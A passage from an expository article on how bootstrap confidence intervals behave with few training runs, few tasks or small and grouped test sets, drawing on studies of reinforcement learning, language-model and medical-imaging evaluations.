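For language models, the evidence is less direct. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared methods for shrinking language models in eight settings, with five seeds each. In five settings, which method was better depended on the seed. The study also resampled seeds and test items together, and in six settings the ranking of the five-seed averages changed in fewer than 5% of resamples. In three settings, the better method depended on the seed even though the ranking of the averages looked stable.

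These results are compatible, since an average over five seeds should be more stable than a single seed. But the resampling only measures how much the average depends on the five observed seeds. The study says this, and also says that its results don't establish that five seeds are enough. Unlike the split-run experiment, it doesn't compare methods known to be equal, so it can't show how often a stable ranking is wrong.

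### When the bootstrap finds too few differences

The bootstrap can also err in the opposite direction. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, studied how to compare the speed of two versions of a program. Running times can vary between compilations of the same source code, between executions of the same compiled program, and between measurements within one execution.

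Kalibera and Jones compiled Mono, an open-source software platform, 150 times and ran benchmark programs 100 times on each build. They drew two random sets of builds, treated them as two different systems, and computed a bootstrap interval for the ratio of the average running times. To make each resample, they drew builds with replacement, then executions within each build, then measurements within each execution. Both sets came from the same system, so an interval that excluded a ratio of 1 was a false alarm.

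The results depended on the benchmark. For Rijndael, an encryption program, the false alarm rate was about 3% with five builds, already below the intended 5%, and fell to about 0.5% with 60. For FFT, a program that computes Fourier transforms, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow with few builds, as they are for training runs, and their coverage approached 95% as builds were added.

| | FFT, fully optimized, fixed memory buffer | Rijndael, fully optimized |
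|---|---|---|
| Spread between build averages | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Spread between executions of the same build | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| False alarm rate | approaches 5% from above | about 3% with 5 builds, 0.5% with 60 |
| Coverage in simulations with normal data | approaches 95% from below | rises to 98–99% with 50 builds |

*Spreads are relative to the average running time.*

Kalibera and Jones traced the low false alarm rates to intervals that were too wide. Their summary describes the affected benchmarks as the ones with high variation between compilations, but their measurements show the opposite: compilation mattered much more for FFT. Their formula for the variance of the overall average explains the pattern. With b builds, e executions per build and m measurements per execution, the variance is

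σ_b²/b + σ_e²/(b × e) + σ_m²/(b × e × m),

where the three σ² terms are the variances due to builds, executions and measurements. The averages of different builds already differ for all three reasons, so resampling the builds alone reproduces the whole sum. Resampling executions within each build then adds the execution noise a second time, and resampling measurements adds the measurement noise a third time. With many repetitions at every level, the bootstrap variance is approximately

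σ_b²/b + 2σ_e²/(b × e) + 3σ_m²/(b × e × m).

For Rijndael, averaging 100 executions with a spread of 3.5% leaves noise of 0.35%, which accounts for most of the 0.4% spread between build averages. Nearly all the variance is counted at least twice, so the interval is about 1.4 times too wide. On a normal curve this gives a false alarm rate of about 0.6%, close to the 0.5% that Kalibera and Jones measured with 60 builds. For FFT, the same calculation gives execution noise of 0.8%, compared with a 3.4% spread between builds, so the double counting hardly matters. With few builds, the missing t multiplier and the narrowness bias raise the rate, which is why Rijndael's rate was higher with five builds than with 60.

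The same nesting occurs in machine learning when an analyst resamples training runs and then resamples evaluation episodes or test items within each run. The second step counts evaluation noise twice. This has little effect if evaluation noise is small compared with the differences between runs. If the noise is large, the interval may be too wide, or it may have about the right width by chance because the double counting offsets the usual small-sample error. Reducing each run to one score and resampling only the runs avoids the double counting but leaves the small-sample error.

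*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found a milder version of this effect in data divided into several types of perturbation. The simulated data had a true mean of exactly 50, and the test was whether the mean was higher than 50. A bootstrap that ignored the types rejected slightly less than 5% of the time, because the mix of types varied between resamples, adding variation that the real design didn't have. Resampling within each type removed that variation, and the test then rejected slightly more than 5% of the time.

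Leaving out a level has a much larger effect than counting one twice. When Kalibera and Jones ran FFT 100 times on a single build of each system, intervals based on the t distribution gave false alarms nearly 60% of the time, and the bootstrap did slightly worse. The extra executions narrowed the interval around the speed of one particular build. Training each method once and evaluating it on many episodes is the same mistake, an extreme case of pseudoreplication.

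Leaving a fitting step out of the resampling can also affect how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. *Excess Separability* (2026) tests whether a language model saw benchmark questions during training, using a probe, a small classifier fitted to the model's internal activations. A bootstrap that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe fixed rejected a true null hypothesis 3.0% to 8.7% of the time, depending on the setting. A permutation test that refitted the probe each time rejected it 2.0% to 2.5% of the time in the same settings.

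## Does averaging over many tasks make up for few runs per task?

Averaging over many tasks only partly makes up for few runs per task. Reinforcement learning researchers usually train each method on a suite of tasks and report one aggregate score, so three runs on each of 26 tasks give 78 scores to average. A bootstrap interval for that average is much better calibrated than an interval for one task, but it is still too narrow. As tasks are added, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval rises toward only about 89% with three runs per task, and about 94% with ten. Coverage is further below these limits when there are few tasks or when a few tasks are much noisier than the rest.

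### Resampling within each task

Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days on one GPU, so most researchers cannot just add runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) judged that bootstrap intervals for a single task are of little use with so few runs. They proposed using the stratified bootstrap to compute an interval for the aggregate score instead. For M tasks with n runs each, the method works as follows.

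1. For each task separately, draw n scores with replacement from that task's n runs.
2. Compute the aggregate score from all M × n drawn scores.
3. Repeat these steps many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the aggregates.

Every resample contains exactly n scores from each task. Drawing from the pooled scores instead would make the number of runs from easy tasks vary between resamples, which would widen the interval for a reason unrelated to randomness in training.

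Google Research's *rliable*, an open-source Python library that accompanies the paper, carries out this procedure. The user supplies one matrix of scores per method, with a row for each run and a column for each task, and chooses an aggregate. The documentation's example uses 50,000 resamples. In a typical recent use of the method, *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) ran three seeds on each of 56 Atari games and resampled the 168 scores 50,000 times.

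### The interquartile mean

Scores from different games need a common scale before they can be averaged. Atari researchers usually set a random agent's score to 0 and an average human's to 1. A few games can produce enormous scores on this scale and dominate the mean over tasks. Agarwal and colleagues mention two algorithms that scored above 50 on James Bond. The median over tasks is instead too insensitive, because it would not change if nearly half of the tasks had a score of zero.

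Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise. It puts the runs from all tasks into one list, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Here is an invented example with four tasks and three runs each:

| Task | Scores | Task mean | Scores in the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5, 1.0 |
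| C | 0.8, 0.9, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| D | 1.2, 6.0, 9.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 |

Eight of the twelve runs scored 1 or less, but the mean over tasks is 1.85, which suggests a method well above human level. The median of the task means is 0.80 and the interquartile mean is 0.83.

In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals and had less bias than the median. Adding tasks does not necessarily remove bias. The median of noisy task means differs systematically from the median of the true means, and the size and direction of the error depend on the algorithm. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median changed by 0.05 points between 3 and 100 runs per game, while the expected interquartile mean changed by 0.006.

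Trimming makes the overall score less sensitive to poor results. In the example, task A contributes only its best run, so a method that fails completely on a quarter of the tasks can do even worse on them with little effect on its score. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the mean because they want a measure that reflects poor results as well as typical ones.

### Coverage on 26 Atari games

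Agarwal and colleagues evaluated their intervals on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. They trained one algorithm, DER (data-efficient Rainbow), 200 times on every game and treated the aggregate over all 200 runs as the true value. For each number of runs per game they tested, they drew 10,000 sets of runs from the 200, computed a 95% interval from each set, and counted how often the interval contained the true value.

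With about ten or more runs per game, percentile intervals had good coverage for both the median and the interquartile mean. With three runs they were too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a higher nominal level might be needed to get 95% coverage in practice. In the appendix, they say that aggregate scores need 5 to 10 runs, compared with at least 20 to 30 for the mean score on a single game. On many individual games, coverage was still below 95% with 30 runs.

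Agarwal and colleagues also compared the percentile interval with three others built from the same resamples: the basic (or pivotal) interval, the BCa interval, and a bias-corrected interval that leaves out BCa's adjustment for skewness. The percentile interval had the best coverage while staying narrow. BCa is more accurate in theory for large samples, but they found it less effective with few runs, probably because it estimates its corrections from the same few scores.

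The design makes coverage look slightly better than it is, because the runs in each set are also among the 200 that define the true value. Each set's average therefore tends to be closer to that value than an average of new runs would be to the real long-run score. For a mean of K runs, the variance of the gap is multiplied by 1 − K/200. At K = 10 this adds less than one percentage point to the measured coverage, but at K = 50 an interval with a real coverage of 94.8% would appear to have 97.5%. Agarwal and colleagues saw coverage above 95% with 50 or more runs, which they attribute to using a finite number of runs to define the true value.

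### What more tasks repair

For the plain mean over tasks, a short calculation gives the size of the error that remains. Let σₘ² be the variance of scores between runs on task m. The variance of the aggregate is

(1/M²) × Σ σₘ²/n.

The bootstrap estimates each σₘ² from that task's n observed scores. As on a single task, the estimate has a random error and a systematic one, the narrowness bias, which makes it (n − 1)/n of the true variance on average.

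Adding tasks reduces the random error in the variance estimate, because estimates that are too high on some tasks offset those that are too low on others. If all M tasks are equally noisy and each has n runs, the combined estimate has M(n − 1) degrees of freedom. Three runs on each of 26 tasks give 52 degrees of freedom and a t multiplier of 2.01 for a 95% interval, compared with 4.30 for three runs on one task. The bootstrap implicitly uses 1.96, which is nearly right for the suite but far too small for the single task.

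Averaging over many tasks also reduces the effect of accidental skewness on individual tasks, because a sum over many tasks is close to normally distributed. It also makes the floor on the false positive rate negligible. That floor exists because three runs on one task allow only ten distinct resamples, while three runs on 26 tasks allow 10²⁶.

The systematic error stays. With three runs, every task's variance estimate is on average a third too small, and averaging many such estimates gives a result that is a third too small. As the number of tasks grows, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval approaches

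P(|Z| < 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n)),

where Z follows the standard normal distribution. The threshold is the same as for a single task, and the coverage comes to 89.0% for n = 3, 92.0% for n = 5 and 93.7% for n = 10. With a finite number of equally noisy tasks, one can replace Z with a t variable that has M(n − 1) degrees of freedom:

| Runs per task | 1 task | 5 tasks | 26 tasks | Limit for many tasks |
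|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 94% | 94% |

*Approximate coverage of a nominal 95% percentile interval for one method's mean over tasks, with normal scores and equally noisy tasks.*

Most of the improvement comes from the first few tasks. The limit is the same for the difference between two methods, so as tasks are added, the false positive rate of the bootstrap test approaches 11% with three runs per task, 8% with five and 6% with ten. On a single task, the rates for two separate groups of runs are 18%, 12% and 8%.

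These figures agree with the Atari experiment, in which three runs were too few and ten were about enough. The calculation applies only to the mean. The interquartile mean has no equally simple formula, but its resamples come from the same sets of scores, which vary too little, so a similar shortfall is likely.

The welfare survey that Hesterberg described, with two people per stratum, is an extreme case. By the formula above, an interval for its mean would have about 83% coverage, even with thousands of strata.

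The narrowness bias depends on the number of runs per task, which is easy to miss because descriptions of the method emphasize the combined number of scores. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, Google's announcement of the library, explain that three runs on each of 26 tasks provide 78 scores for estimating uncertainty. With three runs per task, the standard error is 18% too small, whereas it would be only 0.6% too small if the bias depended on all 78 scores. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) recommends the stratified bootstrap for large suites because it greatly reduces the number of runs needed per environment. More environments do make the aggregate more precise, roughly as more runs would, but they do not raise the coverage of a nominal 95% interval from three runs per environment to 95%.

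### When the tasks count for less than their number

The table assumes equal noise. If a few tasks are much noisier than the rest, they supply most of the variance, and the suite behaves as if it had fewer tasks. A standard approximation for the effective number of tasks is

(Σ σₘ²)² / Σ σₘ⁴.

Suppose that 25 of 26 tasks have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 10. The formula gives 1.6 effective tasks, and coverage with three runs per task is roughly 80%, compared with 88% for 26 tasks with equal standard deviations and 75% for a single task. Means of human-normalized Atari scores can have this problem, because the games with very large scores often also vary most between runs. The interquartile mean drops most of those scores, so it probably benefits more from averaging over the other games.

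Averaging over many tasks helps capture rare failures when those failures can occur on many of the tasks. If every run in the suite has a 10% chance of collapsing, the 78 scores will include about eight collapses, and the interval will reflect them reasonably well. If only one task has this risk, its three runs will contain no collapse 73% of the time, and runs on the other 25 tasks provide no information about it.

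The stratified bootstrap also assumes that scores on different tasks come from separate training runs. This holds for Atari agents, which researchers train from scratch on each game, but not for language models or multi-task robot policies, where one run produces a single model that is scored on every task. A lucky run can then raise many scores together. If any two tasks' scores from the same run have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the mean over 26 tasks is 3.5 times what the stratified bootstrap estimates, and the interval would cover the true value only about 71% of the time, even with a very large number of runs. Resampling whole runs, each with its full set of task scores, preserves the correlation. But each run then contributes only one aggregate number, so the bootstrap has the same small-sample error as it would on a single task.

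### Thirty-seven million runs

Jordan and colleagues were far more pessimistic than Agarwal and colleagues. They concluded that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs per task. They ran eight standard reinforcement learning algorithms on 14 small environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart and navigating a grid. These environments need so little computation that the team could run each of the 112 pairs of algorithm and environment about 334,000 times, or roughly 37 million runs in total. They treated the resulting distributions as the true ones.

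They then simulated 1,000 complete benchmark studies at each of six sizes: 10, 25, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 runs per pair. For each study, they used 10,000 resamples to compute a percentile interval for each algorithm's aggregate score. A study failed if any of its eight intervals missed the true value, and they considered the intervals valid if at most 5% of studies failed.

With eight intervals, a miss is more likely than with one, so each needs a confidence level above 95%. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of intervals. Jordan and colleagues found that dividing by eight still left too many failures, especially in small samples, so they divided by 112, the number of pairs.

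They tried several ways of weighting the scores, including uniform weighting, which treats all environments equally. Adversarial weighting takes its weights from the solution to a two-player game in which one player chooses algorithms and the other chooses the weights that make them look worst. This prevents an algorithm from ranking first only because the weights happen to favor it.

With adversarial weights for both the environments and the baseline algorithms used to normalize scores, the intervals were valid from about 10 runs per pair. The paper is inconsistent about uniform weighting. The main text gives a requirement above 100 runs, while the caption of the coverage plot gives 50, and gives 100 only for a variant with adversarial weights on the environments alone. The simulation tested no sizes between 50 and 100, so the two requirements differ by one step in sample size. It also tested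 none below 10, so it provides no direct measurement for the three to five runs that many papers use.

Adversarial weighting gave valid intervals with few runs because the intervals were wide. With 100 runs per pair, they averaged about 0.18 wide, against 0.15 for uniform weighting, on a scale where most aggregate scores lie between 0 and 1. Jordan and colleagues note that with few runs such intervals overlap too much to separate the algorithms. When they compared sets of 5, 8 and 14 environments, fewer algorithms had intervals overlapping the leader's in the larger sets.

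### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from counting failures differently. Agarwal and colleagues asked how often one interval for one algorithm was right, while Jordan and colleagues asked how often eight were right together. The narrowness bias matters more under the second standard, because stricter intervals depend on the far tails of the distribution. With three runs per task and many tasks, an interval with a nominal miss rate of 5% misses 2.2 times as often as it should, and one with a nominal miss rate of 0.625% (5% divided by eight) misses about four times as often as it should. If the eight intervals missed independently, at least one would miss in 19% of studies with three runs per task, 11% with five and 7% with ten.

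The narrowness bias cannot fully explain the gap. With the stricter division by 112, the same calculation predicts that fewer than 1% of studies would fail at ten runs per pair, but Jordan and colleagues saw more than 5% fail with uniform weighting.

The most likely cause is how Jordan and colleagues normalize scores. The human-normalized scale on Atari uses fixed reference scores. Their main experiment instead subtracts the lowest possible score from both an algorithm's score and a baseline algorithm's average score, then divides the first result by the second. Each of the eight algorithms serves in turn as the baseline, and its average is estimated from the same few runs. If a baseline barely learns a task, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error in it changes the ratio a great deal. The aggregate score can then have a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution that a bootstrap from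 ten runs reproduces badly.

The algorithms may add to the problem. Three of the eight use a partly random step size, the setting that controls how fast an agent learns, which probably makes their scores more variable than those of an algorithm with tuned settings. The strict correction also makes the ends of the interval noisy, because each end sits at about the second or third most extreme of the 10,000 resamples, but this effect is too small to explain the failures.

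The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is the closer match for a paper that compares one new method with one baseline on human-normalized scores, and in that experiment the error with five to ten runs per task is modest. The results of Jordan and colleagues are more relevant to a benchmark that ranks many algorithms or normalizes each algorithm's scores by the others'. Their figure of 100 runs is specific to that design, but their results show that a suite of 14 tasks does not guarantee valid intervals at 10 or 25 runs.

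### New runs and new tasks

All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from repeating the training on the same tasks. They do not account for uncertainty about other tasks, so a method with a real advantage on these 26 games could have none on other games.

The two kinds of uncertainty can differ greatly in size. If the standard deviation of a method's true advantage over a baseline across tasks equals the standard deviation of the paired difference across runs on one task, then with n runs per task, the standard error for new tasks is √(1 + n) times the standard error for new runs on the same tasks. With five runs per task, it is about 2.4 times as large. More runs per task shrink the uncertainty about runs toward zero, but reducing the uncertainty about tasks requires more tasks.

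On 55 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, an option that rliable also offers. The intervals became much wider than when only the runs were resampled, because scores vary so much from game to game. This method also works with one run per game, whereas the ordinary stratified bootstrap then draws the same score for each game every time and gives an interval of zero width.

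D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how badly an interval can do when it omits a source of variation. They built a benchmark for AI agents that operate phone apps, with 15 apps and 387 scenarios, or task templates. Each scenario has many configurations, which differ in the data, the visual theme and the starting screen, and an agent attempts each configuration several times. The attempts come from one fixed model, so differences between training runs play no part. In simulations based on real results, they measured the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the overall success rate:

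| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The first figure is so low because repeated attempts hardly varied. In the real data, agents failed every attempt on about 68% of configurations and succeeded every time on about 32%. Resampling identical outcomes gives the same outcomes again, so the interval was extremely narrow. It could still have been accurate for the more limited question of how the agent would do if it attempted the same configurations again.

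Resampling tasks assumes that they resemble a random sample from a larger population. D'Oro and colleagues make that assumption for scenarios but not for apps, which they selected by hand and so keep fixed in every resample. Benchmark designers also selected the Atari games by hand, so an interval from resampling them describes hypothetical games chosen in a similar way, and it may be of little use for predicting results with a robot or a language model.

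## What changes when the sample is a small set of test items?

Comparisons of language models and medical models often use one trained model per method and resample the test items, such as questions, texts or images. The interval then describes how the same trained models would perform on other items of the same kind, but doesn't account for variation between training runs. Small samples still make the interval too narrow, and when each item is scored right or wrong, the interval's width can shrink to zero.

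### Other items, same model

Here the paired bootstrap resamples items instead of runs, keeping both models' answers to each drawn item together. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which studies language models reasoning under a length limit, compares methods with 4,000 such resamples and describes the result as variation across questions, without retraining. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), which studies misleading hints in multiple-choice tests, also resamples items and notes that its intervals exclude run-to-run variation in the model's answers.

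Whether the omission matters depends on whether the question is about a trained model or a learning procedure, whose performance also varies with the seed, the training data and the tuning. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. A hospital that wants to use one particular model needs to know how that model performs, but a paper that proposes a new training method makes a claim about the learning procedure.

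Suppose two training methods are equally good on average, but the true accuracy of a trained model varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A researcher trains each method once and tests both models on the same 1,000 items. On 10% of the items, one model is right and the other wrong. The standard error from items is √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point, so the item bootstrap gives an interval of about ±2 points. But the true gap between the two trained models has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. Adding the error from items raises the standard deviation of the observed gap to 2.3 points. The interval therefore excludes zero about 40% of the time, even though the methods are equally good.

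With 10,000 items, the interval shrinks to ±0.6 points and excludes zero 77% of the time. Most of these intervals are correct about the two trained models, one of which really is better. They are misleading only when read as comparisons of the methods, and a larger test set makes that error more likely.

### When every item passes

If a model passes all 20 items of a test, every resample also consists of 20 passes, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a model with a true pass rate of 95% gets a perfect score on 20 items 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

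The t interval, which is wider than the bootstrap for a handful of runs, does not help here. Its width is a multiple of the observed spread, which is zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes the same collapse of both intervals when a rare event never occurs in the sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found zero-width bootstrap intervals on a real benchmark, 15 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. (CLT stands for central limit theorem, the basis of the usual normal interval.)

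Pass or fail scores have one advantage over training scores: the pass rate p determines their whole distribution, so there is no separate spread to estimate. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities. For 20 passes out of 20, its lower end is the p for which a perfect score has a 2.5% probability, so p²⁰ = 0.025 and p = 83.2%. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, but with the spread that each candidate p implies instead of the observed one. For x passes out of n, with z = 1.96, it is

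(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4).

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, proposes a repair for the bootstrap itself: add one made-up pass and one made-up failure to the data, then resample as usual. Most resamples now contain at least one failure. These are the 95% intervals for a perfect score on 20 items:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 100% to 100% |
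| t interval | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap with one added pass and one added failure | 86.4% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83.2% to 100% |

The percentile interval misses the true accuracy p whenever p is below 100% and the model passes all n items, so its coverage cannot exceed 1 − pⁿ. When p is 95%, that limit is 40% with 10 items and 64% with 20, and it reaches 95% only at 59 items. Anglin simulated tests of 10 to 250 items with true accuracies from 50% to 95%. At 95% accuracy, the percentile interval covered the true value 38% of the time with 10 items and 66% with 20, so perfect scores caused nearly all of the shortfall.

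BCa intervals did better but still covered the truth too rarely with fewer than 50 items at 90% accuracy and fewer than 75 at 95%. With the two added items, the percentile interval covered the truth about 95% of the time or more at every size and accuracy. Adding two passes and two failures overcorrected, and the interval then often missed the truth because its upper end was too low.

The relevant n can be much smaller than the test set. Recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds, depends only on the true cases. If 10% of 200 texts are true cases, recall is computed from only 20 texts. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are true cases), has no simple interval formula like Wilson's, so the bootstrap is the natural tool. With 30 to 100 texts, 10% of them true cases, Anglin found that the percentile interval for F1 rarely reached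 even 90% coverage. Adding one made-up text for each of the four combinations of true and predicted label brought coverage close to 95% in almost every setting.

The added items work because a test item can only pass or fail. Training scores are not limited to two values, so this method does not apply to a handful of runs.

### Two models on the same short test

When two models answer the same items, only the items on which they disagree contribute to the difference. If all the disagreements favor model A, no resample can favor model B. The 95% percentile interval then excludes zero if fewer than 2.5% of resamples contain no disagreements. With d disagreements among n items, that share is (1 − d/n)ⁿ. Four disagreements are enough on a test of 20 items, where the share is 1.2%, and on a test of 1,000, where it is 1.8%.

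If the models were equally good, four disagreements would all favor the same model 12.5% of the time. This is the same floor on the p-value as for paired runs, with the number of disagreements replacing the number of runs. A benchmark with 1,000 questions can therefore have the same small-sample problem as four seeds if the two models disagree on only four of them.

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with 10,000 resamples per interval. For a single model, bootstrap and normal intervals contained the true accuracy far too rarely on short tests, and even with 100 questions the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals had accurate coverage. For two models on the same questions, every method they tried except the Bayesian ones had far too little coverage on short tests. The Bayesian methods start from a prior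 distribution for each model's accuracy and update it with the results. The simulation favors them somewhat, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they use as a prior. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered at least as well as the normal ones.

### Coverage on real medical scores

Many test items are scored on a scale rather than as pass or fail. In segmentation, for example, a model outlines an organ or tumor, and the Dice score measures the overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1. The model's score is the mean over images, so the bootstrap behaves much as it does for a mean over runs.

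André and colleagues tested confidence intervals on the results of 19 trained models on 12 segmentation tasks and another 19 on 12 classification tasks. For each of the 228 model-task pairs in each group, they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the true distribution. They drew 10,000 samples from it at each of several sizes, starting from 10 test cases, and computed intervals from 9,999 resamples.

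| Coverage with 10 test cases | Mean Dice score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval designed for this kind of score | 92.5% (t interval) | about 95% (Wilson) |
| Bootstrap | 88–89% | 91% (percentile), 88% (BCa) |

*Medians over 228 pairs of model and task, for nominal 95% intervals.*

For ten normally distributed values, the theoretical coverage is 95% for the t interval and about 90% for the percentile interval. Both did slightly worse on Dice scores, probably because those scores are skewed. By 50 cases, BCa matched the t interval and the percentile interval was close behind. For accuracy, the Wilson interval's advantage mattered only below about 25 cases. Test sets that small are common. André and colleagues cite a survey of segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a medical imaging conference, in which a quarter of the papers had test sets of 25 cases or fewer.

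Intervals with good coverage at this size can still be too wide to be useful. With ten cases, the typical interval was about 0.5 wide for classification and 0.2 for segmentation.

The number of cases needed also depends on the score. Percentile intervals reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 cases for the mean Dice score, but needed about 75 for the average distance between the two outlines, which has no upper limit and is much more skewed. Balanced accuracy, which gives rare diseases the same weight as common ones, needed about three times as many cases as plain accuracy to reach 94%. The worst failures involved outliers in segmentation and unbalanced classes in classification. The simulated distributions were fitted to as few as about 50 real test cases, so the simulation omits failures too rare to appear in those cases.

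### Items that come in groups

All these intervals assume independent items. That assumption fails when a model answers each question several times, or when several questions share a source, such as one text passage or one patient. André and colleagues leave the case of several images per patient to a separate study.

Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of a mean:

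1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of items per group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. If a model answers 20 questions ten times each and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, and the 200 answers carry as much information as about 24 independent ones.

Anglin simulated people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true accuracy of 90% and a ρ of 0.11. Intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. This matches the formula, which gives a design effect of 4.2. The intervals are therefore about half as wide as they should be, and an interval that extends half of 1.96 standard errors on each side has about 66% coverage.

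When test items come in groups, the usual remedy is to resample whole groups. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, compares ideas in 1,200 pairs that come from 200 sets of papers. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of the four models unchanged in all 10,000 resamples.

The correction can be far larger when many test items come from the same template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used a benchmark that turns each grade-school math problem into a template with many variants. For one model, the standard deviation of the score between draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Intervals that ignored the templates were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so their coverage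 fell from 99% to 51%.

Resampling whole templates raised coverage from 51% to 85%. Coverage still falls short because the sample now has ten units instead of 100, and bootstrap intervals from small samples are too narrow. The templates came from three difficulty levels, with four from one level and three from each of the others. If the resampling stays within each level, the narrowness bias is that of groups of three or four, and the calculation for benchmark suites predicts about 85% coverage.

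On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu scored public submissions on 40 tasks at a time. Bootstrap intervals made by resampling repositories contained the full-benchmark score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository they never did, because every resample was the same.

Qiu estimates ρ from data outside the test, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the math problems and to 94% or 95% on the programming tasks, even with one repository. On the programming tasks, using the results of three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using those of ten. The method worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage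 with ten templates was only 76%. The estimate of ρ also describes a typical system, and the value for a particular system can differ.

Some analysts resample groups and then items within each group, which Kalibera and Jones found counts the lower-level variance twice. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, Anglin found that this hierarchical bootstrap covered the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% when resampling only people, both with the made-up pass and failure added. The better coverage looks like a coincidence, because double counting inflates the variance in that design by about 20%, almost exactly offsetting the narrowness bias and the missing t multiplier with 20 groups. With three texts per person, the inflation is about 50%, and Anglin found that the hierarchical intervals were too wide.

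### Cross-validation folds

Cross-validation produces several scores from one dataset. In the five-fold version, the researcher splits the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Any two of the training sets share three-quarters of their data, so the five scores are not equivalent to five independent runs. The spread between folds therefore understates how much the average would vary with a new dataset.

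Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation on 2,047 classification datasets. For each dataset, he ran cross-validation on half the rows and checked whether the interval contained the score on the other half. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, contained the held-out score 55% of the time, and the t interval did so 70% of the time. If the scores from the five folds were independent and normal, the figures would be 88% and 95%.

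Part of this gap comes from how Roth measured coverage. The AUC on the held-out half of the data is only an estimate of the true AUC, about as noisy as the cross-validation estimate itself. Even a perfect 95% interval for the true AUC would contain such an estimate only about 83% of the time. By the same rough calculation, Roth's 55% corresponds to a real coverage of about 70%, and his 70% to about 85%. Those are still well below the figures for independent scores. Roth found nearly the same coverage at every dataset size and concluded that the variance estimate was at fault. Stable coverage fits that explanation, but noise in the held-out AUC would also produce it, since both kinds of error shrink together as datasets grow.

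He then compared several intervals on 1,761 datasets:

| Interval from five folds, nominal 95% | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| t interval | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau-Bengio correction for overlapping training sets | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Bootstrap of the dataset, with cross-validation rerun each time | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| 1.96 standard deviations of the fold scores, not divided by √5 | 87.4% | 86.5% |

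Roth recommends the last interval. Its real coverage is probably slightly above 95% after allowing for the noise in the reference score. The result for the Nadeau-Bengio correction is harder to trust because Roth reports identical coverage for two multipliers, although a larger multiplier on the same standard error always gives a wider interval.

Roth attributes the 22.4% for decision trees to their instability, but duplicated rows are a more likely cause. A bootstrap sample of the dataset contains many rows more than once. Unless the software puts all copies of a row in the same fold, about 55% of the rows in a test fold also appear in the training folds. A decision tree can memorize these rows, which raises its score and moves the whole interval upward. Elsewhere in the study, Roth found that copying test rows into the training data inflated the scores of decision trees more than those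 of logistic regression.

Roth did not test the simplest bootstrap, which resamples the five fold scores as if they were five runs. Its standard error is 11% smaller than the usual one, so its intervals would cover even less often than those in the first row of the table.

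## Do improved bootstrap methods repair the problem?

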